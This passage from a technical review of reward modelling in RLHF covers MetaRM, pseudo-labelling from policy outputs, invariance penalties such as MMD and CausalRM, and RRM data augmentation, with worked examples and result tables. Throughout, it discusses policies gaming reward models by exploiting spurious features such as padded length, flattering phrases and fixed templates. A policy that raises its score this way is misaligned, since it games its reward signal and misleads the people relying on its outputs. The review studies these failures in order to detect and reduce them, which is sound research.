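Over three seeds, the policy with the adapted reward model improved faster than one with a fixed reward model, and it also did better on held-out prompts. This result is encouraging because it concerns the policy and not just the reward model's accuracy. However, like the OCRM experiments, the comparison lacks a control for extra training. The adapted reward model was trained further every epoch, and no run trained the fixed one for as long on the preference pairs without the critic. The DIAL runs also halved their learning rates every five epochs to reduce instability, although Wu and Choudhury found that this schedule did not help the baseline.

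The mismatch in the share of good responses should also grow as the policy improves. If half the responses in the preference pairs are good and 80% of the policy's are, exact matching would cause the reward model to treat at least 30% of the policy's responses as bad when they are good. The low weight on the domain term probably prevents anything close to exact matching, and 20 epochs on a few hundred prompts may be too short for the harm to appear. A longer run that tracked the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses would show whether the critic helps throughout training or only while the policy still makes many mistakes.

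## Retraining on the policy's own unlabelled responses

DIAL uses the policy's new responses to match two feature distributions. Other methods train the reward model on these responses without matching distributions. MetaRM uses them to widen the differences between scores, while pseudo-labelling methods predict which response is better and train on the prediction.

Unlabelled responses don't show which ones people would prefer, so preference information has to come from another source, such as the old reward model, agreement among the policy's samples or a larger model. MetaRM and Reward Learning on Policy both beat plain PPO in their developers' experiments, but neither set of experiments showed that the retrained reward model ranked new responses more accurately. An independent re-implementation of Reward Learning on Policy mostly did worse than PPO. Labels from a larger model led to much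 bigger gains but made the policy's output far more uniform.

### How MetaRM works

In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the reward model gave increasingly similar scores to two responses to the same prompt as PPO training went on. They took this as a sign that it could no longer tell the responses apart. The work appeared at AAAI in 2025 as *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*.

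MetaRM measures the spread of the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that the reward model gives to $k$ current responses to one prompt:

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big)$$

Each training step then has four parts:

1. Compute $J$ on a batch of the policy's current responses.
2. Move the reward model's parameters $\theta$ a small distance in the direction that increases $J$, which gives $\theta' = \theta + \eta\nabla J$.
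3. Compute the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on a batch of the original labelled pairs, using $\theta'$.
4. Go back to $\theta$ and update it with the gradient from step 3.

PPO trains the policy against the resulting reward model, and the new policy supplies the unlabelled responses for the next round. Dou and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For 100 test prompts, the table gives the percentage on which human evaluators preferred the trained policy, then the percentage on which they preferred the starting policy.

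| Round | Harmless dialogue | Helpful dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48, 20 | 44, 17 | 54, 30 |
| 2 | 63, 9 | 65, 8 | 57, 31 |
| 3 | 72, 6 | 69, 2 | 63, 22 |
| 4 | 68, 5 | 65, 12 | 77, 16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69, 19 |

With 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to five points, so no single decline is conclusive. But the win rate peaked and then fell on all three tasks, and GPT-4's verdicts showed the same pattern. The learned reward was still rising in the fourth round of dialogue training, which looks like ordinary overoptimisation. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they need GPT-4 or human judges to know when to stop.

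Human evaluators preferred MetaRM's best round to plain PPO by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. However, the baselines don't include several rounds of PPO with a reward model retrained in the ordinary way, so, as with OCRM, the extra rounds could explain much of the gain.

### Wider gaps and better judgement

The term $\sigma(|r_i - r_j|)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model assigns to its own ranking of two responses. Increasing $J$ therefore makes the model more confident in its existing rankings, whether they are right or wrong.

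A reward model that ranks 60% of new pairs correctly, with a score gap of 0.5 points on every pair, has an average loss of 0.67. If every gap widens to 2 points, the model still ranks 60% correctly, but its average loss rises to 0.93. Giving all responses the same score would produce a loss of 0.69.

Wider gaps between reward scores can also change the policy without improving any ranking, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. If the original penalty was too strong, the wider gaps alone would help.

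Dou and colleagues show that the ordinary reward model's score differences mostly fell in the lowest fifth of a normalised range, while MetaRM's were more spread out. They checked accuracy only on held-out pairs from the original preference data, where the two reward models did about equally well. A few hundred labelled pairs from the current policy would show whether MetaRM's wider gaps favoured the better responses. Some of the narrowing in the ordinary model's scores may have been correct, because a policy that has learned to answer well every time should get similar scores for all its answers.

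The original labels in step 3 are MetaRM's only external check. For a reward model that is linear in fixed features, MetaRM gives labelled pairs less influence when fitting them also widens the gaps on new responses, although Dou and colleagues argue that it gives them more. A pair's influence on the gradient is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the winner's lead, so a pair with a one-point lead has an influence of 0.27. This falls to 0.18 if step 2 raises the lead to 1.5, and rises to 0.38 if step 2 lowers the lead to 0.5. In this example, pairs that conflict with the widening therefore count about twice as much as pairs that agree with it.

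This may be useful, because it corrects mistakes that greater confidence would make worse. But it doesn't explain the wider gaps. If training converged, $\theta'$ would minimise the ordinary loss and $\theta$ would be one step short of that minimum, with narrower gaps. For example, if a single parameter scales all the scores, the ordinary loss is lowest at 2 and step 2 adds 0.3, $\theta$ settles at 1.7. Dou and colleagues trained for only one epoch, so their reward models may have been far from convergence.

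### Pseudo-preferences from agreement

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, turn the policy's responses into labelled pairs. After ordinary RLHF, the policy writes ten responses to each unlabelled instruction. A smaller language model groups responses with the same meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. If the largest group contains at least half the responses, its highest-scoring member becomes the winner and a random response from another group becomes the loser. Lang and colleagues then retrain the reward model on both the human and synthetic pairs, and train a new policy from the original starting point.

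This assumes that the policy's most common answer is usually a good one. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and six different wrong answers each appear 10% of the time. About 38% of such questions pass the threshold, and the chosen answer is correct for 97% of those. If the policy instead gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, every question passes and the chosen answer is wrong for 73% of them (with ties broken at random).

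The threshold also filters out many open-ended requests. The request "Describe the life and reign of King Charles II" had an agreement of 0.1, while one to explain scientifically why the sky is blue had 0.6.

A second version treats two responses to the same instruction as two views of the same content, without adding any preference pairs. It trains the reward model's features to keep what the views share and discard the rest. This is an odd goal for a reward model, which has to tell such responses apart, but the usual loss on human preference pairs limits how much the model can discard.

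The experiments used LLaMA 7B. The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Evaluation | PPO | Shared features | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, simulated judges (805 prompts) | 46.8% | 49.1% | 50.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, human judges | 55.1% | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| LLMBar, simulated judges (100 prompts) | 47.5% | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| Vicuna, simulated judges (80 prompts) | 57.5% | 61.3% | 62.5% |

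The gains are consistent but small. Even with 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

The synthetic labels agreed with the simulated annotator only 59% of the time. When the old reward model ranked two random responses instead, its labels agreed 56% of the time, and the resulting policy had a 48.9% win rate on AlpacaFarm. So 2.1 of the 3.4 points gained over PPO came without grouping. Lang and colleagues report no run that repeated the training without synthetic pairs, so variation between runs may account for part of the gain. The synthetic winners were also 14% longer than the losers, which could teach the reward model to favour longer responses.

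Ackermann and colleagues re-implemented the synthetic-pair version as a baseline for OCRM. On TL;DR summaries with Pythia 1B, its win rate over three seeds was 57.1 ± 9.7%, compared with 62.9 ± 2.7% for PPO. In single runs with Qwen 1.5B, its win rate was also lower than PPO's, both on summaries (72.8% versus 80.5%) and on chat (60.8% versus 66.1%). It was higher than PPO's only on chat with Pythia 1B (23.6% versus 21.3%).

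This isn't an exact replication. Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own code, and on summaries they trained this method on 200,000 responses and PPO on 300,000. Still, a standard deviation of 9.7 points suggests that the synthetic labels help in some runs and do serious damage in others. The method may also be poorly suited to summaries, since two good summaries can include different details and end up in different groups.

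### Scattered and systematic errors

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) warns that a reward model retrained on all of its own pseudo-labels performs the same as the initial model, so its method keeps only those above a confidence threshold. Any improvement has to come from how the retrained model generalises from the labels it keeps.

Suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses that form distinct clusters, each entirely good or entirely bad, and the old reward model mislabels 200 of the responses. If the errors are spread evenly, so that 20% of every cluster is mislabelled, a retrained model that assigns each cluster its majority label gets all 1,000 right. But if the 200 errors are one cluster of padded answers that the old model labels good, the retrained model repeats all of them. If the policy then writes padded answers half the time, the error rate rises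 from 20% to 50%.

Policy training makes systematic errors more likely because it favours responses that the reward model overrates. A confidence threshold may not remove these errors, since the old reward model can be very confident about those responses.

In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on maths, general questions and code, with true rewards for only 20% of the questions. With the 3-billion-parameter model, training on those questions alone gave an average score of 75.7. Adding pseudo-rewards for the responses in which the policy was most confident lowered the score to 72.6. Their method, which uses a graph neural network to spread known rewards between similar questions, reached 77.0, and true rewards for every question gave 79.1.

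They also flipped the network's predicted rewards at random while training the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 68.1 without flips. Flipping half of the rewards lowered the score by only 1.0 point. Flipping 70% or 90%, which left the rewards wrong more often than right, lowered it by 10 and 21 points respectively.

Flipping a binary reward with a probability of one half removes all its information, yet the policy trained with rewards flipped this way still scored 67.1, compared with 62.7 when it trained on the labelled questions alone. The method therefore kept about four fifths of its advantage on this model with random rewards. The benefit may come largely from the additional training, so a pseudo-labelling experiment needs a control with random labels as well as one without the extra data.

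Several precautions can reduce the risk of self-training. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for personalised preferences, recalibrates the reward model's confidence using only labelled comparisons and restarts the model from random parameters each round. Mistakes from earlier rounds can still survive in the pseudo-labels, and calibration on labelled data may not hold for new responses. *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* fine-tunes a model on its own majority-vote answers, but discards the fifth estimated to be least like a small set of human-written examples. Across six reasoning datasets, this raised average accuracy from 34.0% to 40.4%. Weighting the loss by the same estimate gave only 34.2%, so the estimate was good enough to rank examples but too crude to weight them.

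*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) labels individual responses by comparing their rewards with a threshold. Its theory requires the rewards of winning and losing responses to be well separated. Using one threshold for all prompts also requires rewards to be comparable between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not ensure.

### Pseudo-labels from a larger model

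A larger model can supply information that the old reward model lacks. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to create "pseudo-labels" for three transfers: from Reddit summaries to news summaries, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime prompts to prompts about violence. Llama wrote up to three responses to each target prompt, and each was paired with the dataset's original response and labelled the winner.

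They compared this with training on source data alone and with two strategies that added target text during supervised fine-tuning but used only source preferences. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on news summaries. The percentage is the win rate against the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. The second number measures how much 16 summaries of the same article differ in meaning, and is zero if they are identical.

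| Adaptation strategy | Fine-tuning only | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 36.1%, 0.46 | 58.1%, 0.24 | 58.8%, 0.35 |
| Source and target text, source preferences | 57.3%, 0.31 | 68.5%, 0.21 | 60.7%, 0.30 |
| Target text, source preferences | 54.9%, 0.30 | 56.8%, 0.30 | 63.1%, 0.31 |
| Larger model's pseudo-labels | 83.4%, 0.07 | 78.5%, 0.07 | 80.2%, 0.25 |

Pseudo-labelling gave the highest win rate in every column, but fine-tuning and DPO led to nearly interchangeable summaries for different articles. Summaries of articles on food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began "The article discusses" and followed the same template. The template appeared in about 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries and 10.5% of the larger model's own, compared with 0.2% of the human references. GRPO, which used a reward model trained on the synthetic pairs to score the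 policy's own samples, kept much more variety at a similar win rate.

Imitating the larger model's writing accounts for only part of the improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues had that model respond to source prompts instead of target prompts, DPO's win rate on news was only 62.9%. With a tenth of the synthetic target data, DPO's win rate was 77.1%, nearly as high as with all of it.

However, the win rates probably overstate the improvement in quality. In a check of 200 synthetic pairs, GPT-5 nano preferred the larger model's summary to the human reference 96.5% of the time. The final evaluation also used GPT-5 nano to compare summaries with human references, so a policy could score well by imitating the larger model's style. The researchers compared the judge with human annotators only on the engineering and cooking questions, where it agreed with individual annotators 62% to 80% of the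 time.

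## Making rewards insensitive to length, flattery and other irrelevant features

In the pseudo-labelling experiments, a fixed template was correlated with high win rates. Length or flattery can be correlated in the same way with favourable human labels in a reward model's training data. A policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better, as in the straight-line example.

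The methods in this section need no target data. Most require the developer to name the irrelevant feature in advance, but one, CausalRM, is designed to separate relevant from irrelevant features automatically. The methods work well on features that researchers added to the data deliberately. The case for using them on length is weaker because length sometimes matters, and a penalty that doesn't match how the labels were generated can make a model more sensitive to the feature it should ignore.

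### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the goal a precise form. Let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if some feature $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and nothing else had changed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

A reward model that is invariant to length gives the same score to longer and shorter versions of an answer if their content is the same.

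Testing directly whether a reward model is invariant requires rewritten texts, which are hard to produce. Ordinary data only allow a test of independence, which is whether long and short responses receive the same distribution of scores. An invariant model must pass some version of this test, but a model can pass without being invariant.

Suppose half the prompts ask for a one-line answer and half for a full explanation, and the responses to each kind are long half the time. A reward model gives 1 when the length fits the request and 0 when it doesn't. Long and short responses each score 1 half the time, so the scores are independent of length, but switching any response between long and short flips its score. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use an example with this structure and prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing the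 feature changes the output. They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only inputs that the feature does not affect. Since adding 100 words to a response changes most of its measurable properties, a strictly length-invariant reward model might have very few inputs it can use.

The gap between independence and invariance also appears in real reward models. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and removes the trend. Across five reward models, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.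 On maths questions, all five ended up favouring longer answers. Policy training depends on how answers to the same prompt compare, so the correlation within prompts matters more than the correlation pooled across prompts.

### The maximum mean discrepancy penalty

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, train reward models towards independence by adding a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions. For scores $r, r'$ drawn from distribution $P$ and $q, q'$ drawn from $Q$,

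$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,q)] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')]$$

where the kernel $k$ measures how similar two scores are. Kernel mean matching reduces the same quantity by choosing weights for the examples, whereas here training changes the scores themselves.

MMD detects more than a difference in averages. If short answers score 0 or 2 with equal probability and long answers always score 1, both average 1. With the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, the three terms of the squared MMD are 0.57, −1.21 and 1, which sum to 0.35.

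Since length takes many values, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into $M$ bins and compare every bin with every other:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. They tried 10, 20 and 30 length bins. Using more bins captures finer dependence on length but leaves fewer responses in each. For example, a batch of 128 pairs split into 30 bins has fewer than nine responses per bin on average, so the estimates are noisy.

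The marginal version of the penalty bins chosen and rejected responses together, while the conditional version compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

### Flattery and biased reviews

For the flattery test, Wang and colleagues built 1,727 examples in which a user asks a question, suggests an answer and says they are unsure. They added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the start of the winning response with probability 80% and the losing response with probability 20%. They then trained Llama 3 8B with PPO against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which all 50 responses contained the sentence, averaged over three PPO runs.

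| Reward model | Prompts with the sentence in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Plain | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The marginal penalty is at a disadvantage here because it can penalize a reward model that ignores the sentence. If such a model gave every winner 1 and every loser 0, its rewards would average 0.8 on responses with the sentence and 0.2 on the rest. Its marginal penalty would be well above zero, but its conditional penalty would be exactly zero.

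The size of the improvement is hard to judge from this measure. It counts a prompt only if every response contains the sentence, so under the conditional penalty the sentence could still appear in anywhere from 20% to 98% of all responses. The user's suggested answer was also correct in every prompt, so the "flattering" sentence was true. The test therefore shows whether a reward model can ignore a stock phrase, but not whether the policy would still agree with a user who is wrong.

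A second experiment used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. Wang and colleagues filtered the training data so that, for example, every positive Yelp review mentioned food. The policy had to classify reviews as positive or negative, and the correct label was the winning response. In the table, the percentage is accuracy on reviews that mention a concept such as food, price or service. The second number is the size of the bias towards one label when the concept appears, so zero is best. Both are averages over three concepts per dataset.

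| Dataset | Plain | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, 13.9 | 97.7%, 3.8 | 98.6%, 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9%, 18.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 | 57.6%, 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0%, 9.9 | 65.3%, 2.3 | 82.4%, 1.8 |

The conditional penalty gave the lowest bias on all three datasets, but it lowered accuracy on IMDB by 16 points. A policy that guesses at random has no bias, so a low bias score at 57.6% accuracy means little. The plain results are also surprisingly poor for an 8-billion-parameter model on an easy task, so some of the gain on Yelp may come from steadier training rather than the concepts. The penalty also needed tuning, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.1 to 3 across the datasets and versions.

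The order reversed on a test of demographic discrimination. The average discrimination score was 0.121 with the plain reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. General quality, as judged by GPT-4o, changed little. To test the effect on length, Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with penalised reward models and 56 with a plain reward model, most of them with an explicit length penalty. Both versions of the MMD penalty gave a better trade-off between length and win rate than the explicit penalty.

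### Choosing the penalty that fits the labels

Veitch and colleagues had already worked out that the version that applies depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. The text causes the label when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and the label causes the text when a customer decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it.

| How the data arose | Independence that an invariant model satisfies |
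|---|---|
| Label causes text | Conditional |
| Text causes label, and a hidden common cause links label and feature | Marginal |
| Text causes label, and the way examples were selected links label and feature | Conditional, if the feature carries no real information about the label |

The flattery test belongs in the first row because Wang and colleagues knew which response had won before they added the sentence. This is consistent with the conditional penalty's large lead.

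In the same example, the wrong penalty can do harm. The reward model whose scores don't depend on the sentence gives an average score of 0.8 to responses that contain it and 0.2 to those that don't. The simplest way to equalise those averages is to subtract 0.6 from the score of every response that contains the sentence. The model was invariant to the sentence before this change, but now adding the sentence to any response lowers its score by 0.6.

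Veitch and colleagues saw this with BERT, an older language model, on Amazon clothing reviews. They trained it to predict whether a product had the tag "Clothing", a case where the label causes the text, and then swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The marginal penalty made the predictions more sensitive to the swaps, while the conditional penalty made them less sensitive. In an artificial version, the spelling of "the" and "a" carried the irrelevant feature. Changing the spelling flipped 1.4% of predictions under the conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best marginal one, which also lost a lot of accuracy.

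The marginal penalty worked better when the task was instead to predict helpfulness votes, where the text causes the label. A model trained without a penalty on data where sentiment and helpfulness mostly disagreed did worse than chance on data where they mostly agreed. The marginal penalty prevented most of that decline but slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training set.

Preference data can be of either kind. When a labeller reads two responses and picks one, the text causes the label. But when a larger model writes one response and that response automatically becomes the winner, as in the pseudo-labelling study by Karouzos and colleagues, the label comes first. A dataset that mixes both kinds of pair has no single correct penalty. The theory also doesn't explain every result, since by its logic the conditional penalty should have suited the filtered IMDB reviews too.

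### CausalRM

A developer may not know which features a policy will exploit. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, presented at ICML, propose a reward model called CausalRM that doesn't need a list. It converts the language model's embedding of a prompt and response into two random vectors, a relevant part $z^c$ with 128 numbers and an irrelevant part $z^n$ with 512. The reward is a linear function of $z^c$ alone. Three other components shape the split:

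- An adversarial head tries to predict the winner from $z^n$, and a gradient reversal layer trains the encoder to make it fail.
- A decoder reconstructs the original embedding from $z^c$ and $z^n$ together, so that the encoder can't simply discard information.
- A KL penalty on each part keeps it close to random noise, which limits how much information it can carry.

With the weights that Yang and colleagues used, the encoder minimises

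$$L_{\text{pref}}(z^c) + 0.001\,\big(L_{\text{KL}}(z^c) + L_{\text{KL}}(z^n) + L_{\text{rec}}\big) - 0.05\,L_{\text{adv}}(z^n)$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ the reconstruction error and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the adversarial head's loss.

They trained maths reward models from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and dialogue reward models from Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on held-out pairs and on other datasets. For the planted-prefix test, they retrained the dialogue models on data in which "Sure, here is the response:" opened 80% of winners and 20% of losers. In the test pairs, winners and losers each had a 30% chance of starting with the prefix. The table gives pairwise accuracy in distribution, then out of distribution. InfoRM passes the embedding through a single narrow vector, and GoalRM adds a contrastive training objective. The MMD row uses Wang and colleagues' penalty,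 with length as the named feature in maths and the prefix in dialogue.

| Reward model | Maths | Dialogue | Dialogue with planted prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9%, 83.0% | 70.6%, 59.7% | 59.2%, 53.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3%, 82.2% | 71.1%, 60.7% | 62.2%, 56.9% |
| InfoRM | 66.1%, 82.5% | 70.8%, 59.8% | 66.8%, 57.3% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3%, 83.6% | – | 67.1%, 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1%, 85.6% | 72.3%, 62.3% | 70.6%, 61.2% |

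On ordinary data, CausalRM's gains over the standard model are modest but larger than the variation between its three runs, which was 0.5 points or less. The gains are nearly as large in distribution (2.2 points on maths and 1.7 on dialogue) as out of distribution (2.6 on both), so most of the benefit may come from general regularisation rather than resistance to shift. On individual datasets, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 66.2% on TruthfulQA but fell from 60.2% to 58.4% on MATH.

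The prefix test gives a much clearer result. If the prefix was added to each test response independently, 42% of pairs had it on one side only. A model that always chose the prefixed response in those pairs, and kept its usual 70.6% accuracy on the rest, would score about 62%. The standard model scored 59.2%, so it seems to have chosen the prefixed response in nearly all of those pairs. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points, and it beat the MMD penalty even though that method was given the feature to ignore.

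The reason CausalRM works so well here is not obvious. In the training data the prefix predicts the winner, so encoding it in $z^c$ lowers the preference loss. The adversarial term pushes anything that predicts the winner out of $z^n$. Both terms therefore push the prefix into $z^c$, the part that sets the reward. The KL penalty on $z^c$ works against this, but removing that penalty lowered in-distribution accuracy on the prefix test by only half a point and out-of-distribution accuracy by 4.1 points.

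Yang and colleagues prove that the relevant part can be recovered up to a reversible transformation. Their proof assumes that the irrelevant features vary enough across several environments and that the learned $z^c$ has the same distribution in all of them. The training loss has no term for environments, so it does not enforce the second assumption.

The ablations suggest that the method is also fragile. On out-of-distribution maths, where the standard model scored 83.0%, CausalRM scored 81.5% without the adversarial head, 81.1% without the KL penalty on $z^c$, 81.6% without the one on $z^n$ and 74.6% without either penalty. Only the version without reconstruction (83.1%) matched the standard model. A developer who gets one component wrong could easily end up with a worse reward model than ordinary training gives. However, accuracy stayed fairly stable when Yang and colleagues varied each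 loss weight around its default. Training also took only slightly longer, at 6.5 hours instead of 6.2.

As evidence of invariance, they report that CausalRM's average reward hardly changes with the length of winning maths solutions. This is an independence check, with the weakness that Fawkes and Evans describe. A more convincing test changed only the final answer of a solution. When a correct answer became wrong, CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model and 29% for InfoRM. This shows that CausalRM is more sensitive to correctness. A similar edit to length alone would test whether it is also insensitive to length.

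### Invariance across demonstrators

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations instead of comparisons, and the demonstrators can supply the separate environments that CausalRM lacks. People who perform the same task share a goal but have different habits. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, keep each demonstrator's data separate and add a penalty for reward functions that fit some demonstrators better than others:

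$$\sum_e \Big( L_e(r) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}\,L_e(w\,r)\big\|^2_{\,w=1} \Big)$$

Here $L_e$ is the loss on demonstrator $e$, and $w$ rescales the reward. If the reward partly reflects one person's preferred route, that person's data fits better with a larger $w$ and everyone else's with a smaller one, so the gradients are not zero. The penalty is zero when the same scale is best for every demonstrator.

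In a small grid world, most demonstrations followed one of three routes to the goal. The ordinary method learned a reward that overfitted the demonstrations, while the penalised method learned one that gave credit to the different routes. Ovinnikov and colleagues then learned rewards for five simulated robots and trained new policies on them after changing physical properties such as body mass and friction. When they varied the change in body mass, the penalty improved the true reward on three robots and did no harm on the other two. However, they report results for the penalty strengths that performed best on each robot, and a developer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose strengths by that measure. The demonstrators also differed only mildly, since those for each robot were a single trained policy with random noise added to its actions.

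Training the reward model alongside the policy can limit shortcuts without an invariance penalty. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), policies trained against a frozen reward drifted far from the experts' response lengths, with average distances of 0.46 and 0.48 in two settings, where 1 represents a length of 2,048. When the reward model kept training, the distances were 0.09 and 0.07. Rewards may still correlate with length, according to the paper, because matching the experts does not require length to be irrelevant.

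### When length is partly relevant

The reward model that checked whether a response's length fits the request should depend on length, but strict invariance would rule it out. The model passes the marginal test only because the two kinds of prompt are equally common. If 70% of prompts needed a full explanation, correct scores would average 0.7 for long responses and 0.3 for short ones, and the marginal penalty would push the model away from those correct scores.

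The conditional penalty would leave those correct scores unchanged, but it can also preserve a bias in the labels. It is zero for any reward model that gives every winner one score and every loser another, even if the labellers chose the winners for being long. The marginal penalty can remove such a bias, but it may remove a real preference too. Someone has to decide how much of the preference for length is legitimate, because the comparisons alone don't show it.

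Researchers who work on length bias acknowledge that correcting for it may remove useful information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are uncorrelated with length, since people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) propose an adaptive correction that doesn't assume longer is always better or always worse. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), they had observed that existing corrections often go too far and hurt performance. Veitch and colleagues make the theoretical point that an invariant predictor leaves out everything the feature influences, including information that would be useful in every domain. For instance, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review that really is more helpful.

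Lamparth and colleagues found that an overly blunt length correction can make a policy less accurate but more confident. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted a fixed amount of reward per token, using four seeds for each penalty strength. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the length penalty, the same training changed neither figure. The penalty probably raised confidence because the policy shortened its answers by dropping expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to score confidence highly anyway. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found none whose evaluation had measured the resulting policy's confidence in its answers.

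Maths problems avoid some of the ambiguity, because a solution can become longer or shorter and still be correct. *One Bias After Another* uses this to build a test from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For each problem, a language model writes a concise correct solution, a padded version of it, and an incorrect solution. The padded versions average 477 words. If a reward model scores the incorrect solution above either correct one, style has affected its scores more than correctness has.

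## Augmenting preference data with altered responses

Instead of penalising a reward model's scores, as in the previous section, a developer can add labelled pairs to the training data. Labelling a pair as a tie trains the reward model to score both responses equally despite their difference, while labelling one response as the winner trains it to score that response higher. Annotators aren't needed because the label follows from how the developer built the pair.

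The two best-known methods, RRM and Crome, raised benchmark accuracy and improved best-of-n selection. But Crome's gains depended heavily on the model that rewrote the answers, and in a 2025 comparison, adding paraphrases lowered accuracy on unaltered text in all four categories tested.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), build the extra pairs from responses already in the dataset. Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", with "Canberra" in bold type as the winner and "Sydney" in plain type as the loser. The method shuffles the dataset and draws two other prompts, say one about boiling eggs and one about train fares, each with its own winner and loser. The six responses form 15 pairs under the Australian prompt:

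- One is the original pair, which "Canberra" wins.
- Eight match an on-topic response with a borrowed one, and the on-topic response wins. Even "Sydney" beats both answers about eggs.
- Six match two borrowed responses, and these are ties.

Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and scores only the response. In the pairs that compare an on-topic response with a borrowed one, each response is preferred four times under its own prompt and rejected four times under other prompts. The preferred response's score margin therefore averages zero across these pairs. Because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, the model can't do better on them than one that gives every response the same score. Any score difference between tied responses also raises the loss on the ties.

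If bold type appears independently in 80% of winning responses and 20% of losing ones, the best-fitting bonus for bold type is 2.77 points with the original pairs and 0.15 with all 15 pairs.

Training on these pairs does not guarantee that a reward model that reads the prompt will ignore such artifacts, although Liu and colleagues state that it leaves them no influence on the preference. A model could give ten points to any on-topic response, 2.77 more if it is bold, and zero to any off-topic response. It would fit all 14 added pairs almost perfectly and still favour bold type among on-topic responses, which are most of what a trained policy writes. Whether the method works therefore depends on whether the network learns this rule more easily than one that ignores the artifacts.

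The labelling rule also assumes that the original loser is an acceptable answer. If the request is harmful, the winner may be a refusal and the loser a set of instructions. The rule then ranks the instructions above a refusal borrowed from another prompt, even if that refusal would suit both prompts. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, where they adjust the preference loss instead of adding pairs. The adjustment depends on a response's relevance, measured by how well a decoder can reconstruct the prompt from it. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs, from 83.2% to 86.8%, but they had to switch the adjustment off for pairs where a safe refusal looked off-topic.

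Liu and colleagues started from 700,000 preference pairs and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They scored half of the added pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept the pairs where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2, which left 2.4 million pairs in total. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2 and are corrected for length.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
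| RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
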